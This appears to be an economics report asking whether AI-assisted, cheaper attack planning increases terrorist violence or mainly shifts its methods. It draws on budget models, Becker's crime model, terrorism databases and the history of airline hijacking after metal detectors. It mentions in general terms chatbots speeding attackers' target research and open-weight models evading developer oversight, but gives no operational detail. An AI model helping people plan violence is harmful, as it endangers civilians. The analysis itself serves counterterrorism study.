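# Do cheaper, AI-assisted attacks increase violence or mostly change its form?

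## What would count as more violence, and what as a change of form?

The economics of terrorism is the study of how violent groups and individuals choose targets and methods with limited money, people and time. A few economists began this work in the late 1970s, on subjects such as aircraft hijacking, and many more joined after al-Qaida hijackers killed almost 3,000 people in the United States on September 11, 2001. The basic idea is that when something becomes more expensive, people do less of it or find a replacement. Most researchers who work on costs have studied what happens when governments make attacks harder, but artificial intelligence may make them easier. A chatbot can find and explain information and help draft a plan for almost anyone at almost no cost, and some attackers have already used one. If attacks get cheaper as a result, the world might see more of them, deadlier ones,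 or about as much violence as before by other methods.

Counting terrorism requires a definition. In *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11*, Gaibulloev and Sandler (2019) define it as premeditated violence, or the threat of it, against noncombatants by individuals or subnational groups who pursue a political objective by intimidating a large audience beyond the immediate victims. Without the political objective, the act is a different crime, such as extortion. The definition excludes violence by governments themselves, though not violence by groups they sponsor, and rebel attacks on soldiers in a civil war.

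Economists also separate domestic from transnational terrorism. An attack is domestic when the perpetrators and victims are all citizens of the country where it happens, as with Timothy McVeigh's 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City. It is transnational when it involves people or places from two or more countries. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) classes the 1993 van bombing of the World Trade Center as transnational because its perpetrators were foreign, even though none of its victims were.

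The boundary between terrorism and other violence is getting harder to draw. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* describes attackers with no coherent political goal who come out of online communities that glorify violence. Some EU states prosecute such people as terrorists and others as ordinary criminals. The same difficulty arises in research on AI. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) groups bombings in Las Vegas and Palm Springs with school attacks in Finland and British Columbia, while ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* opens with a Montreal teenager whom police suspected of planning an ideologically motivated school attack with AI help. This report therefore considers school shooters and other lone attackers without a political aim only where the evidence on AI includes them. The older studies of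 costs are about terrorists.

### Attacks, deaths and methods

"More violence" can mean more attacks or more deaths per attack, which researchers call lethality. A change of form is a change in the mix of attack modes, such as hijacking, kidnapping, bombing, shooting and assassination. These outcomes can move in opposite directions, though people often conflate them.

Whether transnational terrorism got worse after 2001 depends on whether you count attacks or casualties. Gaibulloev and Sandler compare 1968–2001 with 2002–16 and find that the average number of attacks per year fell from 358 to 165, while the average number of casualties per year, dead and injured together, rose from 957 to 1,825. Casualties per attack rose from under three to about eleven, even though the earlier period includes September 11.

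The mix of attacks changed too. Shootings and similar armed attacks rose from 12 percent of transnational incidents to 25 percent because bombings fell from about 162 a year to 57. The yearly number of armed attacks hardly changed (43 before, 42 after). A rising share is weak evidence that attackers have switched to a method, because the share also rises when other methods decline.

Total deaths and deaths per attack can also move in opposite directions. In Burkina Faso in 2023, deaths from terrorism rose by 68 percent while attacks fell by 17 percent, according to Vision of Humanity's *What is the Global Terrorism Index?*, so each attack killed about twice as many people on average as the year before. In 2025, deaths there fell by 45 percent, but deaths per attack still rose because the number of attacks fell even faster, according to the index's 2026 edition on ReliefWeb.

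A simple formula keeps the pieces apart. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use a standard one from risk assessment:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × severity

Attempts are how often people try to carry out an attack, the chance of success is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and severity is the harm a successful attempt does. Kempkey and colleagues apply this breakdown to catastrophic terrorism, but it works for ordinary attacks too. The figures below are invented, with severity measured in deaths.

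| Case | Attempts | Chance of success | Deaths per successful attack | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 40% | 3 | 120 |
| Same attackers, better plans | 100 | 50% | 4 | 200 |
| Many new, less able attackers | 200 | 20% | 2 | 80 |
| Half the attackers change method, with equal results | 100 | 40% | 3 | 120 |

With better plans, attempts stay flat and deaths rise by two thirds. With an influx of amateurs, attempts double and deaths fall by a third. A newspaper that reported only the number of attacks would miss the worse of these two worlds and raise the alarm about the other. (The amateurs would still do damage that a count of deaths leaves out, including injuries and fear.)

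The last row is a pure change of form only if the new method is exactly as deadly as the old one, which would be a coincidence. Methods differ in how often they work and how many people they kill, so a change of form can itself increase violence. A proper calculation therefore applies the formula to each method separately and adds the results. If 50 attackers switch from a method that kills an average of one person per attempt to one that kills two, expected deaths rise by 50 with no additional attacks. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler give a real example, in which airport metal detectors in the 1970s pushed terrorists from hijacking planes towards kidnappings, which had more casualties.

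Severity is also the hardest of the three terms to estimate, because a few very large attacks dominate it. Gaibulloev and Sandler note that September 11 killed as many people as all transnational terrorism from 1988 through 2000. Worldwide, the deadliest attack of 2025 killed 120 people, compared with more than 1,100 in the deadliest attack of 2023. Small totals vary even more. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge* (2026) reports that terrorism deaths in the West rose by 280 percent in 2025, to 57, which implies about 15 the year before. A single attack can produce most of a change that size, so one or two bad years would be weak evidence that AI had made attacks deadlier.

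### What the databases count

Much of the economic research draws on two databases, both compiled largely from news reports. One, ITERATE (International Terrorism: Attributes of Terrorist Events), covers transnational attacks since 1968. According to the University of Toronto's catalogue entry, *ITERATE, International terrorism*, its compilers collected over 13,000 cases up to 2019 from news services, official chronologies and interviews. The publisher, Vinyard Software, now offers data up to 2024.

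The Global Terrorism Database (GTD) covers both domestic and transnational attacks from 1970 onward. START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, maintains it. According to START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021), the GTD includes more than 200,000 attacks up to June 2020. START's definition is broader than the economists' because the attackers' goal may be economic, religious or social as well as political.

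The choice between the GTD and ITERATE matters a good deal because ITERATE covers only transnational attacks. Using the GTD, Bandyopadhyay and Sandler find just over three domestic attacks for every transnational one in 1970–2000, and more than twelve in 2005–2020. A result from ITERATE may therefore be sound but describe only a small part of the world's terrorism.

Comparisons over time in the GTD can mislead. Four organisations have collected the data in turn, starting with Pinkerton, a private security firm. START warns that differences in levels before and after the start of 1998, April 2008 and the start of 2012 may partly reflect these handovers. Almost all of the records for 1993 are missing because they were lost during an office move. The number of recorded attacks jumped in 2012, partly because START had begun using software to sift a far larger pool of news. Changes in data collection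 can also look like changes in the form of violence. The GTD shows domestic hostage-takings rising from about 7 a year before 2002 to 288 a year afterwards, but Gaibulloev and Sandler explain that Pinkerton's clients were foreign corporations with little interest in the kidnapping of locals, so many early cases were never recorded.

The GTD leaves out most plots that never become attacks, which is the larger problem for a question about cheaper planning. START counts an attack only if the attackers were "out the door", on their way to carry it out. Planning, reconnaissance and buying supplies do not qualify. If someone plants a bomb that fails to go off, START records it as an unsuccessful attack. Deaths per recorded attack can therefore fall either because more attempts failed or because the successful ones killed fewer people.

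Foiled plots are hard to count because police may stop one without publicity, so reporters never hear of it, and because it takes judgement to decide whether a plan was serious or just talk. Brookings' *Countering Terrorism* (2016), which examines jihadist plots against Americans at home, calls the public record of completed attacks the tip of the iceberg. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment spent nearly two decades building a list that includes plots, and *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)* (2023) reports that counting only launched attacks would miss 58.2 percent of jihadist attack activity in Western Europe. The attacks that went ahead suggest a trend towards small operations by individuals, but the foiled plots show that networks continued to plan large attacks and were repeatedly caught.

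Whether researchers count plots or attacks can change their findings as well as their totals. *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism* (Hegghammer and Ketchley, 2023) shows that common research designs for explaining terrorism can give different answers depending on which is counted, and that adjusting for the strength of a country's security services does not remove the discrepancy.

Official figures often follow other rules. Europol counted 45 terrorist attacks in the EU in 2025, which the Irish Examiner's *Europol report warns of 'new phase' of terrorism hitting EU* breaks down as 22 completed, 3 failed and 20 foiled. START's rule would include the 25 completed and failed attacks, but only those foiled plots in which the attackers had already set out. If AI doubled the number of people who start planning an attack, and the police caught all the additional ones before they set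 out, Europol's count would rise but the GTD's would not.

### What an attack costs

An attack requires money, materials, the knowledge to use them, time to plan and often helpers, and the attackers risk detection at every stage.

AI is most likely to make knowledge easier to get and planning faster. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, a May 2026 article in the West Point journal CTC Sentinel, concludes that chatbots make research on targets faster and better than searching static web pages. It describes this as a gain in efficiency and finds little evidence of new capabilities. Kempkey and colleagues expect that capable AI agents will also lower some barriers to execution in the future.

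AI helps much less with obtaining materials. A chatbot can describe an object but can't supply it, and Kempkey and colleagues observe that not knowing how to build a weapon has rarely been the only obstacle. AI also seems to save attackers little money, mainly because many attacks are already cheap. Gaibulloev and Sandler describe most kinds of bombing as logistically simple and requiring few resources, and Europol found that most attacks and plots in 2025 used relatively simple methods.

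A lone attacker has traditionally had to choose between working without advice and asking for help from someone who might be an informer. Kempkey and colleagues argue that AI partly removes this choice because it offers guidance adapted to the user without involving another person. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), Subrahmanian expects AI to make propaganda and recruitment easier for groups that still want members.

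It is unclear whether the risk of detection rises or falls. Fewer accomplices means fewer people who could reveal the plot. But using an AI service may give the authorities advance warning or leave evidence, according to the CTC Sentinel article, and Subrahmanian expects AI to strengthen counterterrorism tools as well. An open-weight model, which a user can download and run without the developer's supervision, would leave less evidence with any company.

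These savings will also vary across the world. According to Vision of Humanity, over 90 percent of terrorist attacks in 2023 took place in conflict zones. Some of the countries under severe threat have little internet access; the CTC Sentinel article puts Chad's at 13 percent in 2025. AI could make a real difference to a lone attacker in Europe or North America and still barely change global totals.

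### Do attackers respond to costs?

Making attacks cheaper and easier changes behaviour only if attackers take money and effort into account. Economists assume that they do, and call this the rational-choice assumption. It goes back to work such as William Landes's 1978 study of hijackings, which applied Gary Becker's economic theory that offenders weigh expected gains against the effort and the likely punishment.

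The modest version of the assumption that terrorists are rational is a claim about how they choose their means, and it doesn't endorse their ends. Someone who wants to bring about the end of the world may still prefer an unguarded entrance to a guarded one. The assumption also doesn't require every attacker to calculate. Some will choose the guarded entrance regardless, but if enough others are deterred, the totals will change. Gaibulloev and Sandler make a similar claim about groups, arguing that they adjust their mix of attacks in response to counterterrorism measures in order to survive and stay visible.

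The assumption holds less well for some of the people in the AI cases. Europol describes young attackers with a shallow grasp of any ideology, personal grievances or mental health problems, and sometimes a fixation on violence for its own sake. It is hard to know what such a person would count as a benefit, and so how much cheaper an attack would have to be to tempt them. They may still respond to what is easy and close at hand.

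People act on how difficult and expensive they believe an attack will be, even when they are wrong. The CTC Sentinel article uses the psychological term "false affordance" for a tool that seems to offer something it does not. A chatbot that gives confident but wrong answers could fit that description. It would encourage more people to try an attack without making them any better at it, so attempts would rise while the success rate fell.

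## What does economic theory predict when attacks get cheaper?

Economists predict the effect of a price change with consumer theory, which describes how a shopper divides a fixed income among goods. Anderton and Carter (2006) use the same model for terrorists in *Applying Intermediate Microeconomics to Terrorism*. The goods are types of attack, each with its own price, and the income is whatever the group has to spend. In the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, the economist Walter Enders compares terrorist groups to firms, which also try to economise on scarce resources.

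Bradley, Coyne and Hall point out in *The Political Economy of Terrorism, Counterterrorism, and the War on Terror* that a group can't put the same money, time or knowledge into two different attacks. The model works for any scarce resource, but it is easiest to follow with a single budget.

### One group, two kinds of attack

Take an invented group with 120 units to spend each year. A complex attack costs 20 units and kills ten people, and a simple attack costs 5 and kills one. The group can afford any combination that satisfies

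20 × complex attacks + 5 × simple attacks ≤ 120

That allows six complex attacks, 24 simple ones, or a mixture. The group's choice depends on what it wants. If it cared only about killing people, it would carry out only complex attacks, which take 2 units per death, compared with 5 for simple ones. Six complex attacks would kill 60 people. But most groups also want other things, such as regular publicity, and they use several methods.

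To represent such a group, economists use a formula in which both kinds of attack have value and each additional attack of the same kind adds a little less. A common choice is the CES function (short for "constant elasticity of substitution"). The elasticity measures how readily the group swaps one kind of attack for the other. With equal weights on the two kinds and an elasticity of 2, the formula is

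utility = (√complex + √simple)²

where utility means how well the group has done by its own lights. The mixture that gives the most utility for the money follows a simple rule:

complex ÷ simple = (cost of simple ÷ cost of complex)²

At the starting costs, the right-hand side is (5 ÷ 20)², or one sixteenth, so the group carries out sixteen simple attacks for every complex one. On its budget, that comes to 1.2 complex and 19.2 simple attacks a year, averaged over several years. The table shows what happens when costs change.

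| Case | Complex attacks | Simple attacks | All attacks | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.2 | 19.2 | 20.4 | 31.2 |
| Complex attacks cost twice as much | 0.33 | 21.3 | 21.7 | 24.7 |
| Complex attacks cost half as much | 4 | 16 | 20 | 56 |
| Both kinds cost half as much | 2.4 | 38.4 | 40.8 | 62.4 |

A good defence might double the cost of complex attacks. The group would then nearly give them up and carry out about two more simple attacks instead. This is the substitution effect, in which attackers switch to a method that has become relatively cheaper. The defence would still save six or seven lives a year, even though the number of attacks would rise.

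When complex attacks become cheaper, the number of attacks falls slightly and deaths rise by 79 percent. This change combines a substitution effect and an income effect. The group's old mixture of attacks would now cost 108 units, which frees 12 units of its budget. If the group lost those 12 units, it could still afford the old mixture but would choose 3.6 complex and 14.4 simple attacks, killing 50.4 people. This part of the change is pure substitution, because the group is effectively no richer than before. With the 12 units restored, the group buys a few more attacks of both kinds and deaths reach 56. This second part is the income effect. Here it produces a scale effect, in which existing attackers carry out more attacks because the same resources go further.

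Of the 24.8 additional deaths, 19.2 come from the switch in method and 5.6 from the larger effective budget. So in this case cheaper attacks mostly change the form of violence, and deaths rise mainly because of that change.

If the cost of both kinds of attack halves instead, their relative cost stays the same, so the group has no reason to substitute one for the other. It acts as if its budget had doubled to 240 units, and this scale effect doubles both attacks and deaths.

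### How much depends on the assumptions

These figures depend on the elasticity of 2, which is also invented. With an elasticity of 1, the group would always spend half its budget on each kind of attack, so cheaper complex attacks would leave the number of simple ones unchanged. With an elasticity of 0.5, the two kinds would be complements, so making one cheaper would increase both. Halving the cost of complex attacks would then raise their number from 4 to 7 a year and the number of simple attacks from 8 to about 10.

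Attacks can also be complements, meaning that one makes another more useful. Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, describes the anthrax letters mailed soon after September 11 as a complement to that day's attacks. Different people were surely responsible, but the letters arrived when the public was already frightened, and each event made the other more alarming. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), Enders and Sandler found both substitutes and complements in data on transnational attacks. We can't tell from theory alone which pairs of methods are substitutes and which are complements.

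### When money is not what runs short

The model also assumes that the group spends its whole budget and would do more if it had more. This is doubtful if the budget is money. According to Sandler, the 1993 World Trade Center bomb cost $400 and did $550 million in damage. Sandler, Arce and Enders, in *Second Copenhagen Consensus*, put the material cost of a suicide attack at as little as $150. The September 11 attacks cost an estimated $500,000, when al-Qaida's annual budget was about $30 million, according to Bradley and colleagues. That budget would have paid for sixty such attacks a year, so something other than money must have limited al-Qaida.

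Economists call the scarce resource that limits activity the binding constraint. Suppose both kinds of attack cost half as much money as before, but the group has only 25 trained people, each of whom can work on one attack a year.

If a complex attack takes four people and a simple attack takes one, the group was already using 24 of its 25 people before the price cut. It can now carry out 1.25 complex and 20 simple attacks, which kill 32.5 people, barely more than the original 31.2. This is about half the model's result of 62.4 deaths when money was the only limit.

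If every attack instead takes one person, whatever its type, the group still can't carry out more than 25 attacks, but it has plenty of spare money to replace simple attacks with deadlier complex ones. It chooses about 7.7 complex attacks and 17.3 simple ones, and 94 people die. A shortage of people can therefore cancel most of the effect of cheaper attacks or make it much worse, depending on how many people complex attacks require.

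AI may reduce attackers' need for scarce skills more than it saves them money. If only one member of a group knows how to plan, a chatbot that does half of the planning halves the work that limits the group. The need for secrecy also limits groups. In a paper listed on the University of Alabama's *Working Papers > Terrorism* page, Enders and Xuejuan Su model a group that must choose between letting its members communicate freely and keeping itself hard to infiltrate. They use this trade-off to predict the type, complexity and success rate of its attacks. AI advice could ease the trade-off for a group much as it does for a lone attacker.

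But if a group is short of people who are willing to kill, better planning tools will do little for it.

### Who decides to attack at all

So far the attackers have been a fixed group. Cheaper attacks may also bring in people who would otherwise have done nothing, which is the entry effect. Becker's theory of crime gives a rule for when this happens. A simplified version for attacks is:

attack if pV − c − qF > 0

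Here p is the chance of success, V is how much the person values success, c is the money and effort the attack takes plus anything good the person gives up by attacking, q is the chance that the authorities catch the attacker, and F is how bad the punishment would be. FindLaw's encyclopedia entry on the economics of crime gives a more general form that allows for people who enjoy or dislike risk.

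Suppose a man values a successful attack at 100 and gives it a 20 percent chance of working. He counts the effort as a loss of 15 and arrest as a loss of 20, and he expects a 50 percent chance of arrest. His expected payoff is 20 − 15 − 10 = −5, so he does not attack. If a chatbot halves the effort, the payoff rises to 2.5 and he attacks. If using the chatbot also raises the chance of arrest to 70 percent, the payoff is −1.5 and he does not attack.

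All of these numbers are the man's own beliefs. Landes, in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, likewise defines the probability of capture as the offender's own estimate. False confidence would therefore also lead the man to attack. If he came to believe that his plan had a 30 percent chance of success, his sum would be 5 even if the attack took no less effort.

An episode in Landes's data shows people revising such beliefs. In late 1971 a man using the name D. B. Cooper hijacked an airliner, collected $200,000 and escaped by parachute. Investigators found neither him nor the money. Seventeen more hijackers then demanded a parachute and a ransom, which averaged over $300,000, and all of them failed. Police or guards shot three dead, and the eleven sent to prison received an average of 43 years. By the end of 1972 the attempts had stopped. Landes argues that the expected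 returns had become too low, though changes to the aircraft had also made the jump more dangerous.

Even people with serious mental illness may respond to the risk of being caught. Landes found that courts had sent 15 of 60 captured hijackers to mental institutions before 1973, and 2 of 12 in the following years, when the authorities caught everyone who tried. If disturbed people ignored the risk, their share should have risen as others dropped out, but it fell slightly. But twelve people is a tiny sample, and hijackers in the 1970s may not tell us much about isolated teenagers today.

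The rule looks different again for suicide attackers, who have little reason to fear prison. Sandler argues that a suicide attack can still be a rational choice if the attacker's current life seems bad enough, or if the attacker puts enough value on the group's approval, a reward in heaven or money for the family. He adds that some attackers may not know the mission is suicidal, and that others act under threats to their relatives. For someone who chooses to die, the main sacrifice is their own life, so a tool that saves a few weeks of research hardly changes the total.

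### How many people stand near the threshold

A fall in cost changes the behaviour only of people who were already close to attacking. If AI reduces c by 7.5 for everybody, the new attackers are those whose sum was between −7.5 and 0. People above zero would have attacked anyway, and people below −7.5 still won't.

If 1,000 people in a country have some inclination to attack and their sums are spread evenly between −100 and 0, about 75 of them would cross the threshold. If 1,000 people in another country all have sums of about −80, none would. The same technology can therefore produce different numbers of new attackers in two countries with the same number of sympathisers.

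The rule also limits the entry effect, because even a free and effortless attack would not tempt someone for whom qF is larger than pV. Most people are far below the threshold because they don't want the attack to succeed, which makes V negative for them. It is very hard to find out how many people are just below it, because they haven't done anything yet.

Someone who wants to join an organised group also needs the group to accept them. A chapter in *Radicalization in Theory and Practice* describes this as a market in which leaders of violent organisations "demand" recruits and the relative price of radical activity determines how much of it there is. Cheap AI could raise or lower this demand. A group that can carry out more attacks may want more members, but a group that can replace its researchers and propagandists with software may want fewer.

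### Volume uplift

An increase in attempts can thus come from existing attackers doing more or from new people joining them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, combine both in a measure that they call volume uplift:

volume uplift = (attempts per attacker × attackers, with AI) ÷ (attempts per attacker × attackers, without AI)

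If 100 attackers make two attempts each per year without AI, and 150 attackers make 2.4 attempts each with it, attempts rise from 200 to 360 a year, a volume uplift of 1.8. Attempts per attacker rise by a factor of 1.2 (the scale effect), and the number of attackers rises by a factor of 1.5 (the entry effect).

Murray and colleagues estimated how much AI changes the volume of nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state organisations. Most of the estimates were increases, and the increase for phishing by amateurs was among the largest. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main reason for a change in total harm. One explanation they give is that attacking more often increases the risk of detection. The estimated volume of espionage fell, apparently because AI tools of the time seemed more likely to hinder such skilled attackers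 than to help them.

I would not put much weight on the figures, which Murray and colleagues call illustrative. Nine human experts supplied estimates for one kind of attack, and the team used language models in place of experts for the rest. The figures also describe AI as of October 2025, and today's models are much more capable. A more lasting finding is that the human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance that an attack succeeds. The entry effect is hard to estimate even in a field where attacks are common and companies collect data on them.

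Volume uplift also leaves out changes in how deadly attacks are. In the example where only complex attacks become cheaper, volume uplift is 0.98, which looks like a slight improvement, but deaths rise by 79 percent.

### Why findings about costlier attacks do not simply reverse

The classic studies of substitution look at what happened when one kind of attack became harder. According to the University of Alabama, Enders found that after airports installed metal detectors, other attacks replaced hijackings about one for one. If making attacks harder mostly changed the form of violence, making them easier might do the same, though these studies did not test that.

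Metal detectors made hijacking more expensive compared with everything else a group could do, but AI may reduce the cost of many methods at once, since nearly all of them involve some research and planning. Cyberattacks offer a parallel. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) divides an attack on a computer system into seven steps and finds that AI could help with most of them, at least in research settings.

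Making every type of attack cheaper is more like giving a group a larger budget than like removing a metal detector. Enders distinguishes between policies that block one type of attack, which encourage groups to switch to other types, and policies that cut a group's weapons, funds or personnel, which reduce attacks of every type. If he is right, giving groups more resources should increase attacks of every type, though we can't estimate the size of that increase from studies of metal detectors.

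In practice, costs would probably fall unevenly. Guo and colleagues expect AI to lower the barriers most in the early steps of a cyberattack, such as gathering information about the target. Suppose, in the invented example, that the cost of a complex attack falls by a quarter, to 15, and the cost of a simple one falls by half, to 2.5. The group then carries out 41 simple attacks and 1.14 complex ones. It uses complex attacks slightly less than before, even though they are cheaper, because the cost of simple attacks has fallen more. Deaths rise from 31 to about 53.

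Even when the cost of only one method changes, increases and decreases can have effects of very different sizes. In the example, doubling the cost of complex attacks prevented 6.5 deaths, while halving it caused 24.8 additional deaths. The group started with just over one complex attack a year, so raising the cost could prevent only a few, but lowering it could add many. The gap would be smaller for a group that already relied on complex attacks. Still, if a study finds only modest benefits from making a rare and deadly method harder, it doesn't follow that making it easier would do only modest harm.

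AI also makes peaceful activities cheaper. A chatbot can help with a petition or a job application as readily as with a plan for violence. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler list lowering the cost of nonviolent action among the ways to reduce terrorism, reasoning that people will switch to it. But someone who saves time and money on peaceful activities has more of both left for an attack. Consumer theory doesn't determine which effect is larger.

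The older evidence is least useful for estimating the entry effect, meaning how many new attackers easier planning might draw in. Researchers could see how metal detectors affected hijacking because they had records of hijackings from the years before. Databases of attacks don't include these potential attackers, because they have never attacked anyone.

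## What happened after metal detectors and embassy fortification?

From January 5, 1973, US airlines had to search every passenger and carry-on bag for weapons. This made hijacking much harder almost immediately but left kidnapping diplomats about as difficult as before. Economists could therefore compare attacks before and after the change to see whether attackers gave up or switched to other kinds of attack. Stronger security at US embassies from the mid-1970s allowed a second comparison. Much of the evidence that terrorists substitute one method for another comes from these two cases.

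### The end of the hijacking wave

The first recorded hijacking of a US airliner was in May 1961, when a National Airlines flight from Miami to Key West was forced to fly to Cuba. Hijackings remained rare for several years. Landes used records from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which include failed attempts, to trace the wave that followed.

| Period | Hijackings of US airliners | Hijackings elsewhere |
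|---|---|---|
| 1961–67 | 8 | 19 |
| 1968–72 | 124 | 174 |
| 1973–76 | 11 | 56 |

US hijackings fell from about 25 a year to three. In mid-1973, Time magazine reported that hijackers had seized no domestic airliners in the five months since the searches began.

Until 1972 most hijackers wanted to get to Cuba, some for political reasons and some to avoid prosecution at home. In 1968 the authorities caught 15 percent of hijackers within a year. The share rose to 60 percent by 1972, after airlines began checking passengers who matched a behavioural profile and armed air marshals began riding on some flights. From 1973 they caught everyone who tried to hijack a plane.

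Landes wanted to know how much of the decline came from this rising risk. He related the number of hijackings in each quarter from 1961 to 1976 to the chance of capture, the chance that a captured hijacker went to prison and the length of the sentence, while allowing for factors such as the number of flights and the unemployment rate. Because about half of the quarters had no hijackings, he also analyzed the number of days or flights between hijackings. In both analyses, hijackings became less frequent as the risk of capture rose.

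Landes then fitted the equations only to the years up to 1972 and used them to predict how many hijackings would have occurred without the searches and with the risk of capture held at its 1972 level. He predicted 41 to 60 additional hijackings by the autumn of 1976, on top of the 11 that occurred. (His conclusion gives the upper figure as 67.) He attributes about 55 percent of the reduction to people who never tried because they expected the search to find their weapon, and the rest to the higher risk of capture once a hijacking had begun.

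Landes puts the net cost of screening at $194 million over the period, or between $3.2 million and $9.3 million for each hijacking prevented, not counting passengers' time. His data cover only hijackings. If some would-be hijackers carried out other attacks instead, preventing an attack cost more than he estimated. If all of them did, screening only changed the method of attack.

### Other reasons for the fall

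Some observers thought hijacking was a worldwide fad that would have passed anyway. Landes tested this by using the number of foreign hijackings to measure the fad's strength. He estimated that halving the fad in 1968–72 would have meant 19 to 23 fewer US hijackings, while catching 80 percent of hijackers, rather than the actual average of 45 percent, would have meant 68 to 78 fewer. Foreign hijackings may themselves have fallen when foreign governments tightened security, but this would tend to make the test understate the effect of deterrence.

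An agreement with Cuba is a more serious rival explanation. In February 1973, within weeks of the first mandatory searches, the United States and Cuba agreed to return hijackers or put them on trial. But Cuba had already lost most of its appeal. The share of hijackers heading there fell from 96 percent in 1969 to 25 percent in 1972, partly because news had spread about how Cuba treated them. Landes reasons that if the share had stayed at 25 percent, about three quarters of the deterrence from a higher risk of capture would have been unrelated to the agreement. Combined with his estimate of 55 percent for the searches, this leaves the agreement with roughly a tenth of the total.

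A later study, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero's *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (2005), had far more data, covering 826 hijacking attempts around the world up to 1985. Dugan and colleagues used the number of days between attempts to measure how the rate of new attempts changed after each policy. The metal detectors, the agreement with Cuba and a requirement for local police at every passenger checkpoint were introduced too close together to separate their effects, so they treated the three as one package.

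The model's coefficients are on a logarithmic scale. The coefficient for flights from US airports is −1.598, so the rate of new attempts fell to e^−1.598, or about 20 percent, of what it would otherwise have been. The table converts the other coefficients the same way.

| Type of hijacking | Coefficient | Change in the rate of new attempts |
|---|---|---|
| From US airports | −1.598 | −80% |
| From airports elsewhere | −0.653 | −48% |
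| Not terrorist | −0.996 | −63% |
| Terrorist | −0.644 | −47% (not statistically significant) |

The agreement with Cuba can't easily explain why hijacking attempts fell by almost half on flights from other countries. Metal detectors could, since airports around the world gradually installed them too. Dugan and colleagues also found that the rate of attempts to reach Cuba fell by about a third after a Cuban law made hijacking a crime in October 1970, so part of Cuba's effect came more than two years before the searches began.

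An earlier American order, in January 1972, had told airlines to screen passengers more tightly but let them choose among several methods. It did not reduce hijackings from US airports. Dugan and colleagues suggest this may be because would-be hijackers could notice metal detectors and police much more easily than the earlier measures.

The fall in hijackings didn't last everywhere. Hijackers made 20 attempts on flights from US airports in 1980 and 21 in 1983, about half the 1969 peak of 39, even though the metal detectors were still in place. The United States had no hijackings for eight years from 1992. So the 1973 package probably caused most of the immediate decline, but it doesn't fully explain hijacking in the decades that followed.

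### Most hijackers were not terrorists

Dugan and colleagues expected the 1973 measures to have less effect on terrorists than on other hijackers, since a terrorist may care more about the cause than about going to prison. They conclude that the measures reduced other hijackings but had no effect on terrorist ones, though their estimates are too imprecise to show that there was no effect. The estimate for terrorists is a fall of 47 percent, but it is based on only 123 attempts, and the true effect could be anything from a fall of 77 percent to a rise of 17 percent. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance, and Dugan and colleagues call the support for their hypothesis weak.

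More important for the question of substitution, terrorists by this study's definition carried out only five of the 267 hijackings that began in the United States. Most of the hijackers in the wave that Landes studied wanted transport or money, and kidnapping an ambassador would be of little use to someone who wanted a flight to Havana. Many of them may have given up, but none of the studies tracked whether they turned to other crimes.

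The rise in hijackings before 1973 may therefore be better evidence of what happens when attacks become easier than the fall afterwards. Hijackings became common when hijackers were likely to get away with it, and most of the new hijackers do not seem to have belonged to terrorist groups looking for a better method. The low risk seems to have drawn in new attackers. But the main change then was a lower risk of capture, whereas AI mainly reduces the effort of planning, and saving a few weeks' work might attract fewer people.

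Imitation probably made the wave of hijackings larger. Dugan and colleagues describe a 1986 study by Holden, who estimated that each successful American hijacking for ransom led to two more attempts on average, each successful hijacking for transport led to 0.75, and failed hijackings led to none. Dugan and colleagues found a similar pattern worldwide, in which a run of successes increased the rate of new attempts.

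Imitation of this kind can turn a modest change in success rates into a large change in the number of attacks. Dugan and colleagues estimate that a typical hijacking attempt from a US airport had a 30 percent chance of success before the 1973 measures and a 5 percent chance afterward. If each success inspires two more attempts, as Holden estimated for ransom hijackings, then at the old success rate each attempt leads to an average of 0.6 more, and one initial attempt eventually produces 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 attempts, counting itself. At the new rate, it produces 1 ÷ (1 − 0.1), or about 1.1. Combining estimates from two studies gives only a rough illustration, but it suggests that a tool that made attacks succeed more often could also lead to more attempts through imitation, even by people who never used the tool.

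### What terrorists did instead

To find out whether terrorists changed method, the economists Enders, Sandler and Cauley used chronologies of transnational terrorism that covered several kinds of attack and later became the ITERATE database. In *Assessing the impact of terrorist-thwarting policies* (1990), they compared four American policies from 1973 to 1986: metal detectors, stronger embassy security, tougher antiterrorism laws and a bombing raid on Libya. They judged metal detectors the most successful. But in *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (1990), they found that other kinds of hostage-taking increased as hijackings fell.

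Comparing the average number of attacks before and after a policy can mislead, because attacks come in waves and a busy quarter is often followed by another. The economists therefore used a method that allows for recent attacks. In its simplest form, it looks like this:

attacks this quarter = a + b × attacks last quarter + d × policy

Here policy is 0 before the change and 1 afterwards, d is the immediate effect, and b is the share of one quarter's activity that carries over into the next. Suppose d is −4 and b is 0.5. Compared with what they would have been without the change, attacks are then lower by 4 in the first quarter, 6 in the second and 7 in the third, and the reduction approaches 8, which is 4 ÷ (1 − 0.5). For a single event such as an air raid, policy is 1 for one quarter and then returns to 0, so the effect fades.

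Enders and Sandler extended this in their 1993 paper, which covers six policies and uses quarterly data from 1968 to 1988. They gave each kind of attack its own equation and included recent numbers of the other kinds. With just two kinds of attack, the equation for kidnappings would be:

kidnappings this quarter = a + b × kidnappings last quarter + c × hijackings last quarter + d × screening

A set of linked equations like this is called a vector autoregression. It can show whether kidnappings jumped when screening began (d) and whether they tend to rise or fall after a quarter with many hijackings (c).

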